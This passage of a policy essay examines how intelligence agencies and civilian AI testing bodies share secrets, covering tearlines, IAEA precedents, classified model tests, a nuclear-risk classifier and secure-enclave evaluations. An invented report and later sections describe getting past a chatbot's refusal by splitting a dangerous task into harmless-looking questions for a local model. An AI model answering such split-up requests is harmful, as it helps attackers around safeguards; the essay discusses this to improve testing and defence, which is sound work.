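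The civilian body also needs a secure place to read and discuss classified material. ODNI's *ICPG 404.1 Federal Partner Access to IC Information Technology Systems* sets out how departments with no intelligence unit, such as Commerce, can get access to highly classified computer systems. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the department must have an identifiable need and meet physical security standards. For a body as small as CAISSI, it may be cheaper to travel to an agency's secure room than to build one.

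Joint exercises bring up questions that nobody had written down. Ian West and Keith Gologorsky argued in *Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary on government cyber defence, that realistic exercises expose blind spots that plans and checklists miss.

The FBI leads one such exercise, Prominent Hunt, every year. A joint team collects simulated fallout from an imagined nuclear explosion so that laboratories can work out where the device came from. In June 2026 the Energy Department sent specialists to help the collectors find the right type of debris, and then checked the quality of the samples, according to DVIDS's *Soldiers, airmen validate readiness during FBI-led nuclear forensics exercise*, a US military news report. Collectors who had never worked with a laboratory might not know that it can't use some debris, and it is better to learn this in a rehearsal than after a real explosion.

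An AI version of the exercise could take half a day. The organisers announce that an imaginary model will be released in ten days. They give the agency's team an invented secret report and the civilian team an invented test result, and neither team may show its document to the other. At the end of each imaginary day, both teams write down what they wish they knew. The organisers then compare these notes with the two hidden documents, and any question that would have helped goes on the standing list. Because the secrets are invented, uncleared researchers can take part.

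### A calendar of contact and an urgent channel

Regular meetings keep requests from stalling. They also attract less attention than occasional ones, because if the two bodies met only in a crisis, anyone who learned of a meeting could infer that a crisis was under way.

| Who meets | How often | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| Working-level staff, for each risk | Weekly, for half an hour | Open requests, coming tests, anything surprising |
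| Managers | Monthly | Overdue requests, staffing, expected model releases |
| Managers and working-level staff | Quarterly | Revising the standing questions |
| Heads of both bodies | Twice a year | Priorities and long-running disagreements |
| All of them | Yearly | Joint exercise |

With four risks and two people from each side, the weekly meetings would take eight hours of staff time a week in total. That is a noticeable amount of time for a small body, which could instead meet fortnightly and add a meeting when a developer announces a release.

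A separate urgent channel is for anything that could cause serious harm before the next meeting. Working-level contacts and duty officers on either side should be able to open it without a manager's approval. The other side's duty officer should reply within one hour and find someone with the right clearance and knowledge within four. Within 24 hours, the two bodies should decide who else has to know and what to tell them. A false alarm takes up a few hours, so nobody should get into trouble for raising one.

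The United States has a good precedent for separating a warning from the decision about it. The NSA can issue emergency directives ordering other parts of government to protect military, intelligence and classified systems, and the Department of Homeland Security can do the same for civilian systems. The White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-8* (2022) required the two agencies to set up procedures for immediately sharing these directives with each other. The recipient then had seven days to tell the president's national security adviser whether it would adopt the other's measures, and why. Seven days is too long during an attack, but the duty to give a reasoned answer would suit an AI agreement well.

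President Trump rescinded that memorandum in June 2026. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, keeps the NSA's emergency directives but does not appear to repeat the duty to exchange them. It says only that the NSA director "may" work with the heads of CISA and NIST. The two agencies may still warn each other out of habit, but that depends on who holds the relevant posts.

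The urgent channel also needs a backup. On 17 November the NSA's internal classified network went down, and by evening the agency had closed its campus to most employees, according to Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*. A source told Matishak that the agency's national security work continued, but a CAISSI tester whose only route to the NSA was a secure message to one analyst might have waited a day or more. Each side should keep ordinary telephone numbers for the other's duty officers, and the first call can simply be "Please ring me about the cyber test", with nothing secret in it.

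The contact list should name CISA. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' concern that the Super Intelligence Force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators because CISA is not a member. Those operators are often the ones that need an urgent warning.

### The TRAINS taskforce

The TRAINS taskforce is the closest thing the United States has to a standing forum for this kind of contact. According to NIST, its founding members in November 2024 were the US AI Safety Institute, as chair, and four departments: Defense, through its chief AI office and the NSA; Energy, with ten national laboratories; Homeland Security, with CISA; and Health and Human Services, through the National Institutes of Health.

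It is hard to tell how far the taskforce has grown since. Slides from NIST (2026), dated 27 March, still listed the founding members. By 4 May, NIST's website described participants from more than ten agencies. Several agencies may have joined that spring, or NIST may have started counting agencies within the same department separately. NIST does not appear to have named any newcomers.

The members' stated tasks are to develop tests, assess risks together and run joint red-team exercises. The slides add the goal of passing findings to national security partners "for use in their mission space". That phrase is broad, which matters to developers because the NSA's mission includes breaking into foreign networks. The published goals don't include a matching promise that members will send the centre what they learn from intelligence. NSM-25's 30-day sharing rule partly filled that gap until June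 2026.

One member of the taskforce, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, has named the two people it sent (PNNL, 2024). They are a research psychologist who leads its work on AI literacy and the head of its generative AI programme. Both expected to help evaluate models and find out which safeguards the models need. If other members made similar choices, the taskforce may have brought together more AI expertise than secret knowledge, though two people from one laboratory are weak evidence.

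NIST says the centre had completed more than 40 model evaluations by May 2026. There is no public record of how many of those evaluations the taskforce's members worked on, how often the members meet, at what classification, or whether they exchange written questions. No published example shows an agency's advice changing a test.

Outsiders have had even less information since June. White House officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments and to take down the announcement of its May agreements, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. People familiar with the matter said the centre was still evaluating models and coordinating with agencies internally, so the taskforce may be more active than public information suggests.

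### The Mythos tests disclosed in June 2026

American intelligence agencies used Anthropic's Mythos model to probe their own classified systems. An unnamed official told the Associated Press on 23 June 2026 that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours. Such a finding would justify opening an urgent channel. The tests, whose date is not public, were part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in critical software before attackers do.

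Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had already given a more alarming version on 11 June, when he told a banking committee hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. Warner was arguing for compulsory testing before release, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

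The official's account was narrower. The official mentioned "certain vulnerabilities" without suggesting that they affected nearly every system, and said that finding a weakness within hours did not mean Mythos could exploit it in that time. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, called this distinction crucial.

Neither account is enough to establish what happened. Warner was repeating a conversation, and the official was anonymous and did not rule out that the testers got in later. The NSA declined to comment. Tom's Hardware reported that the testers had paired Mythos with other tools. If so, the speed was not due to the model alone.

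The Economist quoted Warner's remark on 14 June, and about a week later people on social media were claiming that Mythos had hacked the NSA. The article's author, Shashank Joshi, then wrote that leaving out caveats had been a mistake. The official spoke to the Associated Press two days later, twelve days after the hearing.

Several groups outside the agencies may have needed part of the finding much sooner. The public doesn't know what the flaws were or whom the agencies told, so the table is an argument about what each group would have needed.

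| Who | Why they needed to know | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of any commercial software with the flaws | They write the repairs | Product, version and flaw, but not whose network had it |
| CISA, and companies that run critical infrastructure | They may use the same software | Product, repair and how quickly to install it |
| Civilian AI bodies | Their tests may underrate the model | Kind of flaw, tools and human help, time taken |
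| Anthropic | It decides who may use Mythos | What the model did, without details of the networks |
| Congressional intelligence committees | They oversee the agencies | Severity, progress on repairs and a sentence for public use |
| The public | Rumours of a break-in cause alarm | That the agencies ran the test themselves |

The agencies should first have established whether a flaw was in software that others use. If it is, the software's users need a warning, as with the October 2026 flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that on 21 October the FBI, the NSA and CISA publicly told organisations to install the repairs at once or take affected systems offline. So many organisations were exposed that a private warning could not have reached them all. If a flaw exists only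 because of how one classified network is set up, hardly anyone outside needs the details.

There should now be a regular route for handling flaws in shared software. The White House's June order on AI gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse, with advice from the NSA and CISA, to confirm flaws and distribute fixes. The clearinghouse may not have existed when the agencies ran their Mythos tests.

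Civilian AI testers are easy to forget because they don't repair anything. A single sentence would have helped them check whether their own tests gave models too few tools: "With scanning tools and skilled operators, this model finds serious flaws in well-defended networks within hours." The NSA might reasonably have classified even that sentence until it had repaired the networks. Straight Arrow reported that the export controls of 12 June had cut off UK AISI's access to Mythos, so UK AISI couldn't repeat the work itself. Parts of the NSA also lost access for a time, so its testers may have been unable to use the same model to check the repairs.

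A warning about Mythos alone might also have been too narrow. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the government in June that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, the Associated Press reported. If the experts were right, defenders had to prepare for attackers using other models.

The NSA could not have stopped Warner from speaking, since the Constitution protects senators from prosecution for what they say in hearings. But whoever briefs a senator on a secret test can also give the senator a sentence to use in public, such as "our own testers used an AI model to find weaknesses in classified systems within hours, and we are fixing them". Warner could still have used that to argue for mandatory testing.

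## Turning classified reports into something the other side can use

The sentence about Mythos that would have helped civilian testers had to come from a secret report, and agencies have a routine for producing such sentences. They write a tearline, a version of a classified report that can be detached and passed to people with a lower clearance or none. The United States publishes its rules on tearlines, while Britain publishes very little about its own practice. No tearline written for a civilian AI body appears to be public in either country.

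The following report is therefore invented, as are the group and the sources:

> SECRET (invented example). On 3 March a member of Group K told a contact by telephone that he had used AI to prepare an attack on a railway station. An online chatbot refused to help. He then split the task into about a dozen harmless-looking questions and put them to a model running on his own laptop, which answered them. A second source, who has access to the group's leader, reports that the leader doubts the plan would work.

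### Finding out which part is secret

Most of this report is secret because of how the agencies learned it. If the caller discovers that someone recorded his conversation, he will change telephones and the agency will lose a way to collect intelligence. If the group works out who has been talking about its leader, it may kill that person. The facts about AI are less sensitive, since testers have long known that a user can sometimes get round a refusal by splitting up the task.

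In other reports, the fact itself is the secret. If a terrorist group found a way around a difficult step in making a toxin, for example, publishing the method would be dangerous no matter who did it or how they learned it. Rewriting the report can't make such a fact safe to release, so the agency has to find a reader with a security clearance or give advice without explaining why.

Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009), lets American officials classify information only if it falls into a listed category, such as intelligence sources and methods, and they can identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. So a tester who is refused information can reasonably ask which category applies. If the answer is "sources and methods", it is worth asking for a rewrite that leaves them out.

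### Writing the tearline

The agency's writer removes whatever points to a source and makes the remaining details more general.

| In the secret report | In the tearline | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone call on 3 March | Left out | Reveals the interception |
| Group K | "A terrorist group" | The group could recognise itself |
| Railway station | "A public transport site" | Few people knew the target |
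| Refusal, then about a dozen smaller questions | Kept, without the number | Useful to testers, and a common trick |
| Model on his own laptop | Left out at first | Perhaps only the caller and his contact knew |
| The leader's doubts | "It is uncertain whether the plan would work" | Keeps the doubt and hides whose it was |

The invented tearline then reads:

> A terrorist group has used AI to help prepare an attack on a public transport site. An online chatbot refused a direct request. The user then split the task into harmless-looking questions, which another model answered. It is uncertain whether the plan would work. The source is potentially credible.

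The leader's doubts were the hardest detail to handle. Only a few people could have heard them, but leaving them out would have made the tearline more alarming than the report. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), known as Directive 208, requires the facts, judgments and confidence levels in a tearline to agree with the original report, so a writer may be vaguer than the report but not more certain. It also calls for using the least classified reporting when several reports are similar and equally credible. If a developer had already published an account of the same trick, the writer could draw on that and leave out the telephone call.

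The credibility label comes from ODNI's 2012 Directive 209, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, which requires one on raw reports of threats inside the United States. "Potentially credible" means the agency has some basis for believing the source, and "undetermined" means it knows too little to judge. Testers learn little from "potentially credible" because it could apply to both a source with a ten-year record and a plausible newcomer. The directive also requires the agency to tell recipients when it changes its mind about a source, which helps testers more. Otherwise, a civilian body could keep running a test for years after the agency had stopped believing the report behind it.

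Directive 209 requires agencies to attach a tearline to most threat reports under originator control, but it exempts finished assessments that combine all sources. Writers may also leave out several kinds of information, including anything from sensitive foreign partners or in the special compartments that protect much signals intelligence. For the NSA's reports on AI misuse, those exceptions could cover much of what testers want to know.

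Recipients can ask for a tearline if a report has none, or for a fuller one if it does. They must state who will read it and why, and they may suggest the wording. The agency should answer routine requests within seven calendar days and urgent ones within 24 hours. If it refuses, it must give a reason, and the requester can appeal to the head of the agency.

In the invented case, a tester at CAISSI cannot tell from the tearline whether a developer could have monitored the second model. The tester proposes adding the sentence "The second model ran on the user's own equipment." Many people run such models, so the agency agrees. The addition changes CAISSI's work, because a developer cannot ban accounts or monitor use live when the model runs on someone's laptop.

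These procedures mainly cover requests between intelligence agencies, so CAISSI would be wise to put the same deadlines into its agreement with the NSA. Even then, two rounds of routine questions could take 14 of the 30 days that a developer may give the government before releasing a covered model.

### Getting consent and sending it

One agency intercepted the call in the invented report and another recruited the source, so each owns part of the report and has to approve the tearline. Under the executive order, only the originating official, that official's successor or superior, or someone with delegated authority can lower the classification of information.

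An American agency can sometimes pass another agency's full report to a cleared reader without asking the originator. Agencies long followed the third-agency rule, which by default required the originator's consent to pass on any classified information. Executive Order 13526 reversed that default. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sharing other-agency classified information* explains that the recipient may now pass material to another agency or a cleared American organisation unless the originator has marked it as needing approval. The new reader still needs a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know. Documents from before the order took effect still require consent, and other rules apply to foreign governments.

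A cleared CAISSI tester may therefore lawfully receive more than many officials assume. If an analyst refuses to share a report because another agency wrote it, the tester should ask whether the report carries an originator-control marking. ODNI's *ICD 710*, the directive on markings, tells originators to use the least restrictive controls that apply, but a cautious analyst risks little by adding an unnecessary control.

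There is an exception when life is in imminent danger: an agency head, or someone acting for them, can disclose even originator-controlled information to people with no clearance. They must reveal as little as possible, to as few people as possible, and promptly report the disclosure to the originator. The information stays classified, so an engineer at an AI company who receives a warning this way is not allowed to discuss it with colleagues.

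Britain has similar customs but no published counterpart to the American deadlines. Under the government's classification policy, the originator chooses the marking, and recipients need the originator's agreement to change it. British intelligence reports may also come with "action-on" conditions, which require the recipient to get permission before doing anything that could reveal the intelligence. Adding questions to a published AI test or phoning a developer about one kind of misuse could count as such an action. UK AISI would save time by requesting the tearline and permission to act together.

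British governments also treat intelligence from a foreign partner as remaining under that partner's control, but the courts have occasionally overridden this. In 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered the government to publish seven paragraphs summarising American intelligence on the treatment of a detainee, Binyam Mohamed, partly because an American court had already made similar findings public. The American government publicly objected. A civilian body can promise an agency that it will protect a tearline, but a court could still order its publication.

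Once the owners agree, the writer marks each paragraph with its classification level and any limits on use. The agency sends the text through the named contact, and both sides log what was sent and to whom. A tearline may still be classified, though at a lower level than the report, so the recipient has to check the marking before forwarding it to the whole team.

### What a tester can and cannot do with it

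The CAISSI tester can check whether existing tests rely too heavily on direct requests. If they do, a model could pass by refusing a direct request even if it would answer the same request split into smaller questions. The tester can write new tasks that split up a refused request, run them on both online and downloadable models, and ask developers in general terms how they detect such splitting.

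The tester can't use the tearline to estimate how common this behaviour is, because it describes one case that the agencies happened to learn about. The tester also can't ask a developer to find the user's account, because the tearline names neither the chatbot nor the date. Nothing in the tearline establishes that AI made the attack more likely to succeed, since the group might have found the same information with a search engine and a day's work.

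Building the new test around a mixture of shopping centres, stadiums and stations would test the same skill as using a railway station alone, and would reveal less. Stations are the obvious public transport site, so a tester might choose one and happen to match Group K's plan. If the test were then published, Group K would see its own plan in a government document.

### How harmless releases add up

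Releases that are each safe alone can help someone uncover a secret when combined. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 60 groups could be the unnamed one described in a tearline. A public warning to transport operators narrows the list to the 15 that attack transport. A new test of downloadable models fits only three of those. A tester then mentions in a conference talk a language that only one of the three uses, so an attentive reader can identify the group even though nobody has disclosed anything secret.

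The task is even easier for Group K, because it knows its own plans. Once it recognises itself, it can work out which members knew about both the refusal and the laptop. If only two did, it will check their telephones first.

In the United States, Executive Order 13526 addresses this danger by allowing officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a sensitive connection that none of them reveals separately. In the best-known dispute over such a collection, the American government went to court in 1979 to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, although its author, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had worked from open sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. By then each piece had been public for some time, and officials could do little about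 someone putting them together.

Liaison makes the problem harder because two organisations release information and neither sees everything. The agency may not know what UK AISI plans to say at a conference, and UK AISI does not know the secret its publications might reveal. One remedy is a shared log of every tearline and every publication that drew on one, with a named person who compares each new release with the earlier entries. That person needs a high clearance because the complete log may be more sensitive than any single entry. The results of many related tests can leak secrets in a similar way.

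Checking each release takes time, and an overcautious checker could block almost anything, since nearly every fact reveals something when combined with earlier releases. It is reasonable to require the checker to name the secret at risk and the earlier releases that would help expose it. A cleared manager at the civilian body could then challenge the decision.

### Acting on a claim whose source is hidden

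The recipient has to decide how much of a report to believe. Removing names, dates and sources protects the people behind the report, but it also removes much of what a reader would need to spot a fake.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, has faced this problem repeatedly. In early 2003 the United States gave it letters that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The IAEA's experts soon found that the letters were forged, partly because the names and titles did not match the officials in office at the time. A tearline saying that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger would have left out those details, and the IAEA might have spent months looking for uranium.

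A tester who has only a tearline can't examine the original report, but can check whether its claim is plausible by trying it on a model. This works better for disproving a claim than for confirming it, because today's models can do so much that a test may succeed even if nobody has done what the report describes. Suppose the testers think the invented report has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, a similar model should succeed in 95% of good tests. If it is false, the model might still succeed in 70%. A success then raises the chance that the report is true to only about 58%, whereas a failure lowers it to about 14%. These figures are invented, but the imbalance will be common with capable models.

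### How the IAEA handles intelligence

The IAEA relies mostly on what countries declare and what its own inspectors find. According to its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), it received around 700,000 entries in nuclear accounting reports a year, compared with about 150 reports of refused attempts to buy nuclear goods. Intelligence from governments is part of the small remainder, which the IAEA calls third-party information. Some of this turned out to be accurate and some not credible.

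IAEA staff with the relevant expertise assess each item before using it. They keep the material on a computer system separate from the rest of the organisation's and share it only with people who need to know. If an item needs following up, the IAEA always approaches the country concerned first.

The Iranian case tested these rules severely. In 2005 one member state told the IAEA about more than a thousand pages of documents that appeared to describe Iranian work on uranium, high explosives and a missile warhead. Iran said they were forgeries. According to IAEA (2011), agency officials questioned the state that had supplied the documents about its forensic checks and underlying sources. They compared the documents with information from more than ten other countries, satellite images, their own inspections and interviews with people who had taken part in the work. They concluded that the information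 was "overall, credible".

But the IAEA was not free to show Iran all the material. It shared some between February and May 2008, and Iran replied with a 117-page assessment that accepted some names and places but rejected the allegations, focusing on faults of form and format. Iran kept asking for originals or copies. That September, in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, ElBaradei (2008) publicly called on the countries that supplied the documents to let the IAEA share them. He also told Iran to explain which parts were true.

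Both requests were reasonable, but the first weakened the second. Iran could refuse to answer because it had not seen the evidence, whether or not it had anything to hide. In May 2008 the IAEA also could not show Iran that the uranium and warhead projects were connected, and it saw documents linking them only later.

The outcome was mixed. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) found that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suited to coordinating work relevant to a nuclear explosive. Iran confirmed a significant proportion of the information about that organisation but still denied running a weapons programme. The IAEA judged that some activities took place after 2003 but were not part of a coordinated effort. It found no sign of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had admitted, and it described one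 process in the documents as technically flawed.

Like the secret reports, the IAEA's own measurements needed checking, and one of them also caused a false alarm. In 2011 inspectors found 19.8 kilograms less uranium material at a laboratory than the 270.7 kilograms its operator had declared. Three years later the IAEA decided that the difference was within the margin of error.

Intelligence can also arrive too late to be checked. Israel destroyed a building in Syria in September 2007, and the United States did not tell the IAEA until April 2008 that the building had been a nuclear reactor. ElBaradei (2008) deplored the delay in *Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*. He later said the bombing and the late information had "severely hampered" the assessment (Scoop, *UN Nuclear Inspector Calls On Syria, Israel To Fully Cooperate*).

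How much intelligence governments share depends partly on how well the recipient keeps secrets. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that governments often want to expose another country's violations but hold back to protect their sources. Using data on known cases of nuclear proliferation, Carnegie and Carson found that governments shared more once the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Many other things changed over the same period, so the fall in undeclared facilities is harder to attribute to better secrecy alone. They also found that this sharing has a drawback, because countries that supply intelligence choose what the organisation sees and so gain quiet influence over it.

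After the IAEA's 2011 report on Iran, Russian diplomats complained of "intelligence-driven" inspections, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012). LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* quoted former insiders who objected that there was no transparent process for supplying and authenticating intelligence. A government might give documents to an assistant in the director general's office or hold a closed briefing at its embassy, and there was no established procedure for showing the material to the accused country.

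### What an AI body could copy

The most useful practice to copy is questioning the agency that supplies a report. UK AISI may never learn who a source is, but it can ask whether the agency has the original document or only a description, whether a second source had independent access, and what would change the agency's mind. The agency can often answer without identifying anyone. UK AISI should record the answers and who gave them, which would address part of the insiders' complaint about the IAEA.

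Comparing independent sources is harder for an AI body. The IAEA could compare the Iran documents with material from more than ten countries, while UK AISI would rely mostly on agencies of one government. Three of those agencies may report the same claim because they all heard it from the same foreign service. Testers need to ask whether reports share an origin before treating them as confirmation of one another.

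An AI body that has the right model can test a claim in an afternoon, whereas the IAEA needs a country's permission to enter a building and can lose that permission. IAEA staff have visited Iran only once since June 2025, for a check at the Bushehr power plant in September 2026, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). UK AISI had a milder version of this problem when it could not get Mythos 5.1. A body without access to a model can do little with intelligence about it beyond keeping it on record.

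The rule of going first to the accused country needs to change. In the invented case the accused is Group K, and it would be absurd to warn the group. The developer is more like a witness, since it may have records of the refused request and usually wants to stop the misuse. But if the civilian body asks a company to explain or repair something, it can end up demanding answers about evidence it isn't allowed to show, as the IAEA did in 2008. The body should agree with the agency beforehand on what the developer can be told. Directive 208 allows agencies to share intelligence with companies when law and policy permit, so it is realistic to ask for a second tearline written for the developer's engineers.

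If the agency refuses, the civilian body can still change its own tests, since a mistaken test wastes only some time and money. It should not publish a finding against the company on that evidence alone. An urgent danger may justify asking a developer to act immediately without an explanation, but the developer can fairly expect one later, or at least confirmation from an independent reader of the report.

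An AI body cannot copy the IAEA's pace. Ten years passed between when the IAEA first saw the Iran documents and when it issued its final assessment, while a model may be obsolete within a year. Testers will usually have to act on a claim they have only partly checked, so each test based on a tearline needs a date by which someone asks the agency whether it still believes the report.

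## Testing models against secret knowledge

When an agency's secret is a dangerous fact, such as an unpublished way round a difficult step in making a toxin, the agency can't safely share it through a tearline. But it can still test whether a model can recall or derive the method, and tell others only whether it can. This requires a classified test, meaning an evaluation whose questions, threshold or results are secret.

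The agency can run the test in its own building and report a result. It can also turn its knowledge into unclassified warning signs that a company uses to build a filter. Or both sides can put their secrets into a protected computer that releases only an agreed output. Developers and software makers have described the filters and protected computers in some detail, but agencies have published almost nothing about the tests they run themselves.

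### Running the test inside the agency

The agency needs to run the model on its own machines. If its testers typed a secret question into a company's ordinary online service, the question would reach the company's servers, where an engineer might read it or accidentally add it to training data. The answers can be secret too, especially on nuclear weapons. The company therefore delivers a copy of the model to a classified facility, or installs its service on a network there.

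No agency appears to have published its procedure, but testing probably goes roughly as follows. The agency and the developer first agree which version to test, with which safeguards and tools. The agency's specialists then write questions and a marking guide from what they know. For the toxin, they might describe the difficult step and ask for alternatives without hinting that one exists. They run each question several times, because a model's answers vary. It would also be sensible to run some public questions for which the developer already has the model's score, since a much lower score would suggest a faulty installation. After the specialists mark the answers, a reviewer decides what the agency may share, such as a grade from one to five. The agency then sends the grade to the named contact and deletes the model.

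In the best-known case, the NNSA, the American nuclear-weapons agency, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) made the tests public that November. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA staff spent a year in a secure environment trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of the models. Outsiders therefore know that the method is workable, but Anthropic's account gives no results from that year.

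A grade is easy to release because it contains so little information, but this also means the developer can't check it. If a specialist marked a wrong answer as right, the developer would see only a worse grade. Executive Order 14409, which put the NSA director in charge of deciding which models are "covered", has the government share its cyber assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained of "a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest". According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the government's review of the Astra model "productive", but that doesn't show whether OpenAI learned its score.

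### Turning secret knowledge into a filter

The NNSA then drew on its year of tests with Anthropic to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, signs that distinguish a conversation about developing weapons from one about power stations, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that it could share with Anthropic's staff. The specialists therefore had to decide only once what they could release, whereas a tearline needs a new decision for every report.

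Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones. The NNSA could not hand over its secret material to test the classifier, and Anthropic did not want to give the government its users' conversations. Anthropic instead used example prompts from the NNSA to generate similar ones, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put their number at more than 300. Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked the labels. The two sides repeated this cycle to make the classifier more precise.

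In the test that Anthropic reported in August 2025, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since its only errors were misses, nearly three-quarters of the prompts must have been concerning (3.8% ÷ 5.2% ≈ 73%), and only about 80 were harmless. With so few harmless prompts, the lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4% would still raise none about one time in 20.

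The false-alarm rate matters because harmful conversations are rare in real use. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 conversations in 100,000 are harmful and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff would have to review about 1,000 false alarms to find nine or ten real cases. The test prompts also came from the same examples and experts as the classifier, so they could show that Anthropic had understood the list, but not whether the list left something out.

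Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. It flagged some harmless conversations when events in the Middle East prompted discussion of nuclear weapons. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught deliberately dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running, so the test was fair. However, Anthropic published no detection rate for live use, and nobody can count the harmful conversations the classifier missed.

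The company offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic's *Genesis Mission partnership* listed the classifier among the company's past projects with the Energy Department and proposed wider cooperation. The company's dispute with the Defense Department over military use of Claude then affected this relationship. On President Trump's instructions, the Energy Department began to review all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology, an NNSA spokesperson told Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*. The spokesperson did not say whether joint work on the classifier would continue. Anthropic could presumably keep running the classifier without that work, but it would need the NNSA's experts to update the indicators.

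Indicators work well in subjects where dangerous questions look different from ordinary ones. For example, few students need to know how to shape the explosives in a warhead. In biology, a vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask the same question about growing a virus, so a list of topics would flag many honest researchers. A filter also detects only what users ask about, so somebody still has to test whether the model's answers would work. And it protects only models that a company runs itself, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the filter.

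A civilian AI body could apply such a list beyond a single company's filter. UK AISI, for instance, could use the indicators to write its own unclassified test prompts and compare how well several developers' filters handle them.

### Testing inside a protected computer

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains protected computing with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. Each could send their balance to a computer running a program that both have read. The program names the richer one, deletes everything and shuts down. But the computer's owner could look into its memory or secretly run a different program.

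Some processors have a secure enclave, which guards against this. The chip encrypts everything the program holds in memory with a key that the computer's owner cannot read. It also produces a fingerprint of the software it is running, signed using a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. Before sending anything, each millionaire can compare this fingerprint with that of the program they read.

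In a model test, the developer's secret is the model and the evaluator's is the set of questions. The procedure that Trask and colleagues describe has six main steps:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to run a test, and one of them rents and starts the enclave. The host can switch it off but gets no other special powers.
2. Each side checks the signed fingerprint of the software.
3. If necessary, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the questions, so that each can write code that will fit the real ones.
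4. Each side uploads its real material and code. It may black out parts of the code if a program confirms that those parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
5. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the output to whoever the two sides chose, and shuts down.

PySyft, the software that manages these steps, comes from the non-profit OpenMined. OpenMined had earlier helped outside researchers study the video platform Dailymotion without compromising its users' privacy, as *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes.

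UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined tried out an enclave in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the pilot used stand-ins for the secrets: GPT-2 (an old public model) and five rows from a public set of biology questions. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, but moving the files, running the test and delivering the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest of the time preparing, reviewing and approving the computation, even though everyone was on the same call. A real test with thousands of questions and a company's lawyers would take far longer. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a joint computation when neither had a real secret at stake.

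On 27 March 2026, the US centre signed a research agreement with OpenMined, according to NIST's *Announcement* (2026). They will study tests in which the data, the model or the questions must stay confidential, for national security or other reasons. NIST's only examples of uses were measuring AI's effects on the workforce and on productivity. No results appear to be public yet.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), a Google DeepMind post published in August, announced the first test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of the company's smaller models. The questions came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber attacks. AVERI, a non-profit institute, carried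 out the evaluation. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the same model with its own private questions about harmful content.

The protection works only if the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude against the user. In this pilot the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model and ran the service that checked the fingerprint. AVERI also could not inspect all the code, because rewriting Google's private software so that outsiders could check it would have taken too much engineering. Trask and colleagues disclose both problems, and AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that some code remained hidden. That seems reasonable for a benchmark, but an agency with an unpublished route to a toxin would have good reason to refuse.

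Such an agency would probably want the enclave on its own premises, with its own staff checking the fingerprint. The developer would then have to worry about physical attacks, because the agency would hold the machine. Researchers have broken earlier kinds of enclave by inducing faults in the chip or measuring its behavior as it runs. A national laboratory that both sides trust might be a better host, and a model that is already due to run on the agency's network may not need an enclave.

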